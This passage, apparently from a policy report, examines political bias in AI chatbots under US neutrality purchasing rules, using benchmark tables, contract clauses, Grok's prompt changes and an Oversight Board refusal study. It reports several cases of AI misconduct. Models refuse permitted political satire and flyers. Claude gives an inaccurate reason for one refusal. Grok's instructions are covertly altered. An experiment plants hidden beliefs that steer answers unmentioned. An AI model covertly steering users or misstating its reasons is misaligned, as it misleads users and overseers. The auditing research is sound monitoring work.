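| Old version | 600 | 100 | 300 |
| New version A | 350 | 350 | 300 |
| New version B | 200 | 100 | 700 |

Version A has moved further to the right than version B and no longer favours either party on average. But a user asking about a single subject is as likely as before to get a slanted answer. Version B still leans slightly left, but it treats far more pairs equally. Version A would therefore rank first in a study that measured only average position, but second in one that counted only biased pairs.

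Released models show a similar pattern. On Phan and colleagues' scale of policy preferences, Grok 4.3 is at +3.0, closer to the midpoint than Claude Opus 4.7 at −5.0 or GPT-5.5 at −8.0. But Grok treated matching subjects least alike, with a Sentiment Consistency of 25.2%, compared with 39.3% for Claude and 38.0% for GPT-5.5. Claude scored higher than Grok on this measure under all four graders that the researchers tried. A government that judged these models by their distance from the political centre would therefore choose the least consistent one.

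Hedging can also move a left-leaning model's average toward the centre, because it makes answers milder. Nogueira and colleagues found both more hedging and a rightward drift, so some of the drift may come from weaker statements of the same views. The Brookings researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, refused to answer quiz questions much more often than Claude Sonnet 4 had. Refusals can't be placed on the political spectrum, so a company can make its model's slant harder to measure without making its ordinary answers fairer.

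### Consistency scores by release

Phan and colleagues also ran their paired prompts on older models, so their scores roughly track equal treatment over time. The table groups most of the models they scored by release date. The last period includes GPT-5.2 because OpenAI released it on December 11, 2025, the day Vought issued the memo.

| Model | Released | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Average |
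|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Before the order | 28.1% | 53.5% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o | Before the order | 28.4% | 52.4% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | Before the order | 27.6% | 66.8% | 47.2% |
| o3 | Before the order | 34.7% | 87.2% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5 | Between order and memo | 42.6% | 86.8% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | Between order and memo | 31.9% | 72.3% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | From the memo on | 35.4% | 50.8% | 43.0% |
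| GPT-5.5 | From the memo on | 38.0% | 76.3% | 57.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Before the order | 48.6% | 24.4% | 36.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Between order and memo | 29.8% | 59.0% | 44.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | From the memo on | 34.2% | 62.5% | 48.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | From the memo on | 39.3% | 64.3% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Before the order | 40.2% | 85.3% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | From the memo on | 40.5% | 72.8% | 56.6% |
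| Grok 3 | Before the order | 30.4% | 78.5% | 54.4% |
| Grok 4 | Before the order | 26.8% | 74.2% | 50.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Between order and memo | 47.4% | 87.6% | 67.5% |
| Grok 4.2 | From the memo on | 37.4% | 82.7% | 60.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | From the memo on | 25.2% | 71.5% | 48.4% |

The four developers' scores did not rise together after either date. Claude's average improved by about seven points between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.7, though not at every release. Google's average fell by six. Grok's rose by 17 points between Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, then fell until Grok 4.3 scored slightly below Grok 4. Someone who looked at xAI in November 2025 could have credited the order with a large improvement, but that improvement had disappeared a few releases later.

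OpenAI's result depends on whether GPT-5 is counted as a model from before or after the order. The four OpenAI models in the table from before the order average 47.4%, and the four from after it average 54.3%, an apparent gain of seven points. But GPT-5 came out too soon after the order to have been much affected by it. Moving GPT-5 into the earlier group makes both averages 50.8%, which eliminates the gain. GPT-5 also did well on OpenAI's own test, showing about 30% less bias than earlier models, but its successors lost much of its lead on the consistency scores.

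Most of the large swings in scores have little to do with party. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, Sentiment Consistency fell by 7 points and Helpfulness Consistency by 36. Helpfulness therefore accounts for about five-sixths of the drop in the average, and it accounts for about nine-tenths of the recovery from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5. A model that becomes more cautious with everyone will score lower on helpfulness even if it remains equally fair.

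Sentiment Consistency is therefore the better measure of partisan bias, but it can also be misleading. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, has the highest score in the table, but it was so unhelpful that it had little chance to treat the two sides differently. OpenAI's models generally score higher on Sentiment Consistency from o3 onward than in the GPT-4 family, an improvement that began in April 2025, three months before the order.

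OpenAI released o3 and GPT-4.1 within days of each other, but their averages differ by almost 14 points, which is more than the difference between most successive releases. This suggests that the kind of model a company releases can affect the score more than the politics at the time. One plausible reason for the gap is that o3 reasons at length before it answers and GPT-4.1 does not.

These scores also depend on the wording and the grader. Grok 4.1 Fast, the best of the commercial models, had a Sentiment Consistency of 71.0% on one template and 18.0% on another. GPT-5.5's average was 11 points lower when DeepSeek V4 Pro graded its answers than when GPT-5.5 graded them itself. A change of a few points between releases therefore isn't good evidence of a trend.

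### How slanted models were in 2026

In the summer of 2026, it was still easy to get one-sided answers from AI models. Schaul (2026) asked six models the 30 questions from the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall for the *Washington Post* article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* The system prompt limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. A reporter marked whether each answer included a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both. The *Post* also asked every question five times and had a small OpenAI model classify the results. That model agreed with the reporter in 98% of cases, and the shares of each type of answer remained fairly stable.

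The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the *Post*'s figures for each model.

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

GPT-5.5 gave only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers and Claude in 57%. Grok gave more purely right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave even more purely left-leaning ones.

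The test has 30 questions, so the difference between Claude and Grok is one answer, while the difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is 22. A re-examination of the test showed that its word limit also inflates the totals. OpenAI and Google told the *Post* that they could not reproduce its findings, and Anthropic objected that the test does not reflect how most people use its products.

Counting both-sides answers as balanced also rewards false balance. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer territory for resources. The *Post*'s scoring counts that answer toward Gemini's 93%, although most Republicans and Democrats would probably regard conquest as outside normal debate.

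The Decoder concludes that Trump's push for "anti-woke" AI has not changed the left lean of chatbots so far. The *Post*'s test can't establish this, because it measured how slanted the models were in June 2026, not how slanted they would have been without the order. GPT-5.5, for example, might have given even more one-sided answers.

The earlier survey used the same questions but is a poor baseline because it allowed longer answers and measured how slanted they seemed to the public. OpenAI's models ranked as the most slanted in both studies, and Google's among the least. DeepSeek's models seemed neutral in the survey but ranked second for left-only answers in the *Post*'s test. DeepSeek's models may have changed between the studies, or the shorter answers may have left out their right-leaning arguments.

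Newer chatbots show equally strong patterns on a different kind of question. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) tested the consumer versions of Claude Opus 5 (at two settings), Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini Flash 3.6 and a chatbot from the French company Mistral. Twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026, each of these five configurations scored the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions on the US from −5 to +5. The average scores were +2.65 for Obama's actions, +2.04 for Biden's, −0.67 for those of Trump's first term and −2.95 for those of his second. All five ranked the administrations in the same order.

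These scores don't measure partisan bias directly, because the actions differ and a fair judge could also score them differently. Vasilyev notes that agreement between models doesn't make them right, and Claude Opus 5 helped choose the actions. Still, more than a year after the order, chatbots from several companies could judge the two parties' presidents very differently when simply asked for scores.

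A model's apparent politics also depend on the user. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, held 7,500 conversations with six systems and randomly varied the simulated user's political identity. On abortion, OpenAI's model adopted the position of every kind of user. Grok accommodated only conservatives. Claude took a position 35% of the time with strongly conservative users and almost never with anyone else. A tester who never reveals a political identity would miss these differences, as well as any change a company makes to how its model treats one party's supporters.

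### Changes between releases

Comparing releases relies on a model staying the same until its developer announces a new one. Vasilyev found three changes that were barely visible or invisible in the interface. On five days between September 15 and 21, 2026, both settings of Claude Opus 5 became more neutral. The share of actions they scored as zero, meaning no material long-run effect, rose to 8% at one setting and 14% at the other, compared with at most 2.5% on other days. Comments with words such as "uncertain" or "contested" roughly doubled.

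The episode ended on September 22, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, although Vasilyev was still using Opus 5. Anthropic had published no change to the system prompt, and the cause is unknown. A researcher who tested Opus 5 once during that week and once afterwards could have reported that the model had become more opinionated.

Mistral's chatbot changed when the company moved Vasilyev's account to a new interface. The average strength of its scores, ignoring sign, fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and its confidence dropped by about a point on a five-point scale. A neutrality requirement might produce a similar change, but this one coincided with a product redesign. A model becoming more cautious at a politically convenient time is therefore not enough to show that politics caused the change.

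In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue that researchers should send models the same questions every day or week and keep the answers. Otherwise, nobody can find out later how a chatbot would have answered at the time. Researchers can rerun an old model while its developer still offers it, as Phan and colleagues did, but this doesn't recreate the system prompt, search results, filters and stored personal information that shaped what users saw.

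*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) followed a dozen models through the 2024 campaign. The researchers asked 12,000 election-related questions almost daily and collected more than 16 million responses (Fortune, 2025). They found both gradual drift and sudden jumps in the models' responses, and known updates explained only some of the jumps. Because this archive predates the order, it could be used to measure how much models normally change in a few months. However, many of the questions concern the 2024 election and would mean something different if put to a newer model.

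*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that tracks refusals. Every two weeks, it prompts models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. In the summer of 2025, GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost all topics, as OpenAI had said it would. GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel rose in August, during the war in Gaza. In September, GPT-5 began refusing text on medication abortion as Texas legislators passed a bill on the subject. Metaxa and Engler report that the abortion refusals returned to normal a week later. The timing suggests that companies may react to the news, but neither team treats it as proof.

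### Why the timing can't settle the cause

To estimate how models would have changed without the order, researchers usually need a comparison group that the order did not affect. The series by Nogueira and colleagues has no such group. Phan and colleagues tested models from DeepSeek and Mistral, which could serve as one if the two companies have no federal business, but scored only one release from each.

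Companies also changed many other things at the same time. A new release may differ from the previous one in size, training text, post-training and reasoning. The meaning of a test question can also change when a party adopts a position it used to oppose. Comparing scores can't show which of these changes caused a difference.

Companies may also have acted before the order. Dai and colleagues note that OpenAI changed its moderation policy in February 2025, shortly after Trump took office, to prioritize "intellectual freedom". The scores would look the same whether OpenAI was preparing for rules it expected or had other reasons. If it was preparing, some of the order's effect came before its date, and a comparison that treats early 2025 as unaffected by the order will underestimate the effect. If it had other reasons, the change is part of the earlier trend, and crediting it to the order would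 be a mistake.

The order's requirements also came in stages, from Trump's signature in July 2025 to GSA's clause in October 2026, so it has no single starting date. The large companies release models so often that some release will closely follow every stage. A researcher who looks for a change after each stage, across several companies and measures, will probably find one by chance.

### A better comparison

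A stronger study would follow companies that sell to the US government and companies that do not, then compare how much each group changed. Economists call this approach difference-in-differences. The estimate is:

Effect of the order = (sellers' score after − sellers' score before) − (other companies' score after − other companies' score before)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the sellers' average Sentiment Consistency rose from 30% to 40%, while the other companies' rose from 28% to 35%. The sellers gained 10 points and the others, which had no federal contracts to protect, gained 7, so the estimated effect of the order is 3 points. Subtracting the others' gain removes improvements that all companies would have made anyway, such as those from better reasoning.

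Comparing the two groups works only if both would have changed by the same amount without the order. Researchers can't prove that, but they can check whether the groups moved together before July 2025, which requires several earlier releases from each company. DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba could be in the comparison group, and Timoneda's study shows that one set of conversations can be used on both American and foreign systems. Companies like these have published the weights of many older models, so researchers could get the missing earlier scores by running those models on Phan and colleagues' prompts.

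The comparison group also has problems. China requires AI companies to produce content that reflects "core socialist values", as Dai and colleagues point out, so a change in Chinese rules could look like an effect of the American order. Companies may also train on one another's outputs. If a Chinese developer trained its model on answers from a newly neutral ChatGPT, the order would affect both groups and the estimate would be too small. From July 2026, the FTC's proposal may have influenced any company with American customers, so the comparison is most reliable before then.

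The small number of companies is harder to overcome. If a study compared four sellers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI) with DeepSeek and Mistral, there would be 15 ways to pick four companies out of the six. Even if the order had no effect, the four sellers would show the largest gain of those 15 groups about 7% of the time. That is the lowest p-value this test can produce, so no result could meet the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, however large the effect. Adding a third comparison company would raise the number of combinations to 35 and lower the minimum p-value to about 3%. Testing more prompts on the same six companies would not lower it.

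Researchers could partly solve the problem by comparing topics within each company. The order focuses on race and gender, so if it caused a change, models should have changed more on those subjects than on taxes or gun control. However, public complaints have focused on the same subjects, so this comparison would work best alongside the one between companies.

If a developer supplies federal agencies with a special version of its model, testers could also compare that version with the public one by sending both the same prompts on the same day. A difference would show what the developer changed for government customers, though not necessarily because of the order. The comparison would not detect changes the developer made to both versions.

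Together, these studies would need:

- scores for several releases from every company, before and after July 2025, with the same prompts, settings and grader;
- separate results for each political side and topic, so that a move to the right can be distinguished from more equal treatment;
- a measure of accuracy, in case models became more balanced by giving weak claims more room;
- a dated record of federal contracts and bids, including sales through resellers;
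- a dated record of changes to models and system prompts, including unannounced ones;
- access to government versions of the models.

Outsiders can produce the first three with public models and enough money. Agencies and companies hold some of the records of contracts and model changes, and they alone control access to government versions. OMB's memo already allows agencies to ask vendors for system prompts and bias test results. If agencies published what they received, with dates, researchers could begin to match changes in the models to changes in the rules.

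## Cases in which a government or an owner set the standard

Better evidence of how officials and owners use their power over a model comes from the contract terms US agencies have written, the changes Elon Musk's company made to Grok, and the way models answer questions about governments that punish criticism. Comparing model releases reveals little about how that power is used.

### The Energy Department's contract clause

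Vought's memo left agencies to write their own contract terms. The Department of Energy issued its terms in Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05 on May 8, 2026, about two months after OMB's deadline for updating buying policies. The department's contracting officers must add a clause called "Ensuring Unbiased AI Principles" to new contracts in which AI is a predominant part of the purchase.

The clause goes well beyond the memo's minimum of four documents. By default, a contractor's AI system may not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Trump's order bars developers from "intentionally" encoding partisan judgments, but this sentence of the clause has no such limit, so a slant picked up from training text could breach it. The contractor must also:

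- test for systematic ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, using paired prompts where feasible, and summarise the results if the department asks;
- check every year, or as often as the department specifies, that the system still complies;
- correct any material, systematic bias that the department identifies, at no extra cost;
- describe, on request, the system prompts that materially affect the model's behaviour;
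- put the same terms into subcontracts at every level.

If a contractor breaks the clause, the department can send a written notice and set a deadline for a corrective plan. After that it can withhold payment, switch off particular AI features, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or end the contract. A bad performance record could hurt a company's later bids to other agencies, so the threat of one may be a stronger incentive than the threat of losing one small contract.

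The department still sets no pass mark for bias. The clause also leaves unclear who chooses the questions, because it refers to "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites". Contractors who write their own tests can choose ones on which their models do well, but if officials write the tests, contractors depend on the officials' view of what is neutral.

The word "viewpoint" causes another difficulty. Read literally, the clause forbids a model to disadvantage any viewpoint unless the user asks for a particular perspective, but accurately explaining the causes of climate change disadvantages the view that humans have no part in it. The contractor must also make the system accurate and well grounded in evidence, and the department doesn't explain which duty prevails, so a cautious company might respond with false balance.

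The required tests for demographic bias also fit awkwardly with the rest of the administration's policy. The order's only example of an ideological dogma is DEI, yet it has led to a contract that requires companies to look for unequal treatment of demographic groups. The FTC fears that companies will distort answers to avoid liability for discrimination. A contractor that finds a demographic disparity will have to correct it without appearing to impose an ideology.

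The clause leaves out much of the department's AI work. It does not yet apply to management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the national laboratories. The department says the policy is hard to apply to basic and applied research and promises further guidance. It also exempts national security systems and may exempt common commercial products in which AI is a minor element, such as Microsoft Office.

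### GSA's clause and the missing test case

GSA buys for much of the government, so its terms could reach more companies. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered contracts for AI capabilities in general. Pullin and colleagues report that the June version concerned LLMs that process government data. Companies continued to object. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that firms including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir criticised the unbiased AI principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

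No agency appears to have publicly rejected, corrected or dropped a model for breaching the neutrality principle. That is weak evidence that the models comply. In early December 2026, the Energy Department's clause was only seven months old, and GSA's had been in force for less than seven weeks. Agencies don't normally publish correspondence with contractors about defects, so a vendor could receive a complaint, edit its system prompt and keep the contract without the public finding out. An agency might also choose another bidder without saying that political slant influenced its decision.

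Agencies can now demand a correction from a vendor, but researchers don't know whether any agency has done so or, if one has, whether the model's answers became fairer. If an agency had published a complaint, the vendor's correction, and test results from before and after the correction, researchers could trace the rule's effect on one model.

### Why reading the system prompt isn't enough

Trump's order lets a vendor show that it complies with the neutrality principle by disclosing its system prompt, among other documents. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) examined whether system prompts control models reliably enough for that disclosure to show compliance. They searched the literature on system-level instructions, narrowed 923 records to 287 papers, and compared the claims in those papers with the assumptions behind government policies.

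Some papers report that instructions reduce bias or enforce a company's policies. Others report that models stop following instructions in long conversations, follow a user's request over a rule that is supposed to outrank it, or behave differently when the same instructions are reordered. Rewording an instruction can also change its effect, and a prompt that works on one model may not work on another. An official who reads the instruction "treat both parties fairly" therefore learns what the developer asked for, but not how the model will respond to an angry question about immigration.

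Neumann and colleagues mainly criticize the structure of OMB's memo. In it, Vought lists four kinds of extra information that agencies may request. System prompts come up under three of them (training, controls for business customers, and changes made by third parties) but not under the fourth, model evaluations. From this omission, Neumann and colleagues infer that the memo rests on an unstated assumption that reading a prompt is enough to judge what it does. They also object that the memo treats prompts as fixed documents, although developers can revise them at any time and several companies may each add a layer.

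The criticism slightly overstates the problem with the memo as a whole. Vought never wrote that officials could check only the prompt, and he also suggested asking for the results of paired-prompt tests, which measure the combined effect of the prompt and the model. But he made both requests optional, so an agency that collected the prompt and skipped the tests would make the mistake that Neumann and colleagues describe.

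The Energy Department avoids much of this problem by requiring tests and annual checks, but its rules on changes are weaker. A contractor must give advance notice of material changes to the model's architecture, training data, safety policies or content moderation if they are reasonably likely to affect neutrality. That list omits system prompts, so a contractor could argue that editing only the prompt requires no notice.

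### Detecting a change that nobody announced

An outsider can sometimes detect such an edit from the model's answers. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical test that other researchers had designed to find out whether two chatbots use the same system prompt. It works as follows:

1. The auditor asks the model a set of general questions on a topic, several times each, and saves the answers.
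2. Later, the auditor asks the same questions again.
3. A separate program turns every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The auditor averages the lists for each batch and calculates how similar the two averages are.
4. For each question, the auditor mixes the old and new answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the similarity, repeating this many times.
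5. If fewer than 5% of the random splits are at least as dissimilar as the real batches, the auditor concludes that something has changed.

The random splits show how much the answers would vary by chance if the model had not changed. The auditor needs no access to the weights or the system prompt.

Kröger and Barkett simulated hidden steering by adding biased sentences to system prompts. In one experiment the sentences gave the model a religious belief, and in another they told it to believe a political conspiracy theory and let that belief influence its answers without mentioning it. The auditor's questions covered politics in general but not the conspiracy theory. A final experiment added a conservative Christian outlook to the long system prompt that xAI had published for Grok 4. The table combines the results for all the models in each experiment.

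| Change to the system prompt | Detected when present | False alarms when nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| Religious belief (three models) | 222 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
| Hidden belief in a conspiracy theory (three models) | 185 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
| Conservative Christian outlook (Grok 4) | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

These detection rates are very high, but the test detects changes in a model's answers whether or not they involve political bias. It would flag a company that made its chatbot fairer, and it might flag one that corrected a spelling mistake, since the test's original designers found that even typing errors in a prompt can produce a detectable shift. Such an audit might also flag what happened in one week of September 2026, when Claude Opus 5 scored more presidential actions as neutral for no known reason. Someone would still have to read the answers, or run a paired-prompt test, to decide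 whether a change had anything to do with politics.

The test also needs a first batch of answers from before the model was slanted. If a developer slants a model before releasing it, later batches will match the first and the test will miss the slant. Kröger and Barkett tried only changes to the system prompt, so they don't know how well the method would detect changes made through further training or altered search results. The Grok experiment repeated a single modified prompt, so its perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems.

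At a 5% threshold, an auditor who checked 20 topics every week would get about one false alarm each time, even if the model never changed. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but make subtle steering easier to miss.

These audits would be most useful alongside published prompts. If a company posts every revision, an auditor can check whether each shift in the answers follows a revision. If a large shift doesn't, the auditor would have reason to ask the company what it had done. The Energy Department could run the same check on its contractors without waiting for them to report a change.

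### Grok's changing instructions

Grok is the clearest case of an owner trying to correct what he saw as political bias. Musk has promoted it as a truth-seeking alternative to chatbots he considers "woke". In December 2023, after Grok scored as left-leaning on a test, he said xAI would move it closer to political neutrality. During 2025, changes to its instructions repeatedly caused public controversy.

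| Date in 2025 | Change to the instructions | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| February | Grok was to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Trump spread misinformation | Users discovered the line, and xAI removed it and blamed an employee |
| May | Somebody altered the prompt for Grok on X, Musk's social network | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions |
| Early July | Grok was to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported | On July 8, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, and xAI deleted posts and withdrew the instruction about politically incorrect claims |

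After the May incident, xAI called the change unauthorised and began publishing Grok's system prompts. But it never released the altered prompt, as Kröger and Barkett note, so outsiders can't test how particular sentences in it produced the answers.

Publishing prompts did not prevent the July failure. Many observers blamed the new line about politically incorrect claims in the published prompt. On July 12, however, xAI apologised and attributed the posts to separate code that had fed the bot outdated instructions for 16 hours and made it imitate extremist posts by users. If that account is right, someone who studied only the published prompt could have blamed the wrong sentence. Neumann and colleagues describe this problem of layered instructions.

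*The New York Times* measured a rightward shift in Grok's answers that July, strongest on the economy and government. Answers to about a third of the newspaper's questions moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. xAI could therefore change Grok's politics quickly, but not in the same direction on every topic. The company also released a new model, Grok 4, that week, which makes it harder to tell how much of any change in the public chatbot came from its instructions.

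Later tests don't suggest that Grok became reliably neutral. Grok 4.3 had fairly centrist policy preferences, but Phan and colleagues found that its Sentiment Consistency was low.

The owner's idea of neutrality also affected what counted as an error. Musk complained publicly when Grok gave answers he considered left-wing, and xAI then adjusted it. A developer with the opposite politics could have used the same method to push the model left and called the change a correction. The February instruction went further by protecting Musk himself and Donald Trump from criticism.

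The Pentagon made an agreement with xAI in July 2025, the month of the Hitler posts, and the administration later expanded its use of Grok despite these failures and the warnings that Hickok describes. The agreement predated both the neutrality order of July 23 and OMB's contract rules of December, so it broke neither. The later expansion is more relevant to how evenly officials will apply the rules, but it doesn't prove favouritism, because agencies could have examined newer versions of Grok and found them acceptable.

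### China's political test

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, regulate companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. Their products must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity.

A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 sets targets for how often a company's model refuses questions. The company should keep at least 500 questions that the model ought to refuse, and the model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. The company should also keep at least 500 questions that the model ought to answer, on subjects including China's political system and history, and the model should refuse no more than 5% of those. A company therefore can't pass by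 making its model refuse everything about Chinese politics, and the answers the model gives must also meet the content rules.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) provides some evidence on how Chinese models answer. The Board is a body of experts that rules on content decisions by Meta, which funds it through an independent trust. The Board asked models for yes-or-no answers on whether various leaders and governments had done a good job, whether users should support them, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against them.

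Two DeepSeek models were far more favourable to China's authorities than to most others. Among the questions about China that the models answered, all 60 of DeepSeek-V3's answers favoured the government, as did 84% of DeepSeek-R1's 56. Both always advised against protesting Chinese authorities. R1 did not favour every government that restricts speech, since only 2% of its answers about Turkey were favourable. Both models were also fairly favourable to Cambodia, at 67% for R1 and 61% for V3.

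The Board ran these models on an American company's cloud service, from an internet address in Australia, with the service's optional safety filters turned off, so the favourable answers probably came from the models themselves and not from a filter in DeepSeek's Chinese app. A business outside China that downloads DeepSeek's weights could get the same slant even with no connection to China's regulators.

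The results are consistent with China's rules having shaped the models, but they don't isolate the rules' effect. DeepSeek may have trained on a lot of Chinese text that censors had already filtered, or its staff may have been cautious without officials asking them to be. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare models trained on similar text by companies inside and outside China's legal system. Two models from one company are also too few to represent the Chinese industry.

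### The Oversight Board's wider test

The Oversight Board mainly tested whether models avoid criticising governments that punish criticism. In March 2026 it sent seven kinds of prompt to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The prompts covered four leaders or institutions in each of ten jurisdictions, and the Board sent every request five times. Technical failures reduced the 14,000 planned responses to 13,524.

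The Board chose five places that actively enforce laws against political criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). Two of the prompts asked for critical material, one for a protest flyer and the other for a satirical limerick. On average, models refused 34% of these requests when they concerned places that enforce such laws and 14% when they concerned the others. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026), a commentary on the results, gives a figure of 45% for China.

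The averages conceal large differences between models.

| Model | Refusals for permissive places | Refusals for restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

In this study, American models from Google and Meta refused to criticise restrictive governments as often as DeepSeek-R1 did. DeepSeek stood out for its favourable answers about China. The two Gemini models also behaved very differently from each other, so a single company policy can't easily explain Google's results.

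Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III, but none against Xi Jinping, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or the king of Thailand. When it declined to criticise Turkey's president, it said it couldn't target political leaders "regardless of country", even though it wrote the flyers against Trump. The Board warns that a model's explanation of its own refusal is not reliable evidence of why it refused. An official who asked a chatbot whether it had a neutrality policy could be misled in the same way.

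Laws against criticism don't explain the whole pattern. Taiwan protects political speech, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for material criticizing its authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Models may have learned to treat anything involving Taiwan as sensitive because of its dispute with China. Their training may also reward warnings about danger to protesters. Of 232 responses advising against a protest in a restrictive country, 57% mentioned risk, compared with 12% of 145 such responses about permissive countries.

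On the opinion questions, the models were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments than restrictive ones, and Llama 4 Maverick often cited human rights when it advised against supporting a restrictive one. This is evidence that the models did not simply favour repressive rulers, even if they refused to help people protest against those rulers.

The study found a pattern consistent with government influence, but it did not show direct pressure on the companies. The Board says it can't determine the cause, and suggests training data, post-training and companies' concerns about legal risk as possible causes. The study used only English prompts and covered a small, deliberately chosen group of countries. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* reports that companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment.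 The Board wants the companies to publish records of government requests and their responses, which could show whether officials had intervened.

Censorship can also affect a foreign model through its training text. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study published in *Nature* in May 2026, which found that American models are vulnerable to this when they train on government-influenced text in other languages. ChatGPT said that people don't generally consider China a democracy when asked in English, but that it depends on the definition when asked in Chinese. The researchers found no evidence that governments had intentionally tried to influence chatbots' answers, but a state that censors its newspapers for domestic reasons could still change what an American chatbot writes.

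Neither the American order nor the FTC's proposal deals well with influence of this kind. The FTC is concerned with companies steering their systems toward undisclosed ideological objectives, but it may be that nobody at the company chose this slant. Calvert contrasts the Oversight Board's data with the FTC's examples, all but one of which he describes as hypothetical. The May 2025 change to Grok comes closer to the FTC's theory because somebody secretly altered the instructions. However, xAI's claim that it had not authorised the change would complicate a case against the company.

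### Censorship laws and purchasing rules

In the Grok case, the person who controlled the model changed its answers, and the new answers moved partly toward his own views. DeepSeek's favourable answers about China are consistent with a government's rules having the same effect. Both cases support the claim that political demands can change a model's answers, but neither supports the claim that the change will be toward neutrality, and its direction may depend on who makes the demand.

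The American purchasing rules differ from these cases in ways that matter.

| Case | Who decides what is acceptable | Whom the demand binds | How a violation can come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's content rules | The state, which lists forbidden content | Companies serving the public in mainland China | Set tests and official supervision |
| Grok in 2025 | The company's owner | Staff at xAI | Complaints from the owner or the public |
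| OMB's memo | Each federal agency | Vendors that sell LLMs to the agency | The vendor's documents and users' reports |
| Energy Department clause | The department's contracting officers | Its contractors and their subcontractors | Contractors' tests, users' reports and official complaints |

An American company that refuses the government's terms can still sell to other customers, while a company that rejects China's rules can't lawfully offer its chatbot to the Chinese public. The American rules are also worded to apply equally to all political sides, with no list of leaders to protect or conclusions to reach, and vendors can challenge officials in court. Under the memo's minimum requirements, a vendor can submit documents without changing its model, which gives officials less control over answers but also makes bias less likely to fall.

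The Oversight Board's results offer some evidence that, by March 2026, eight months after President Trump signed the American order, it had not led companies to make their public models shield him from criticism. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick all wrote every flyer against Trump that the Board requested. However, the Board did not test versions made for federal agencies, and Llama 4 came out before the order.

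Neutrality requirements become more like a censorship law as agencies move from collecting documents to judging answers. The Energy Department can require a correction after it "reasonably determines" that a contractor has materially failed to comply, and no published bias threshold limits that judgment. An official could use this power to make a contractor treat both parties alike, or to object only to answers that embarrass the administration. If agencies published their complaints with the disputed answers and the contractor's test results, outsiders could compare how agencies treat different vendors and check which way each correction moved the model.
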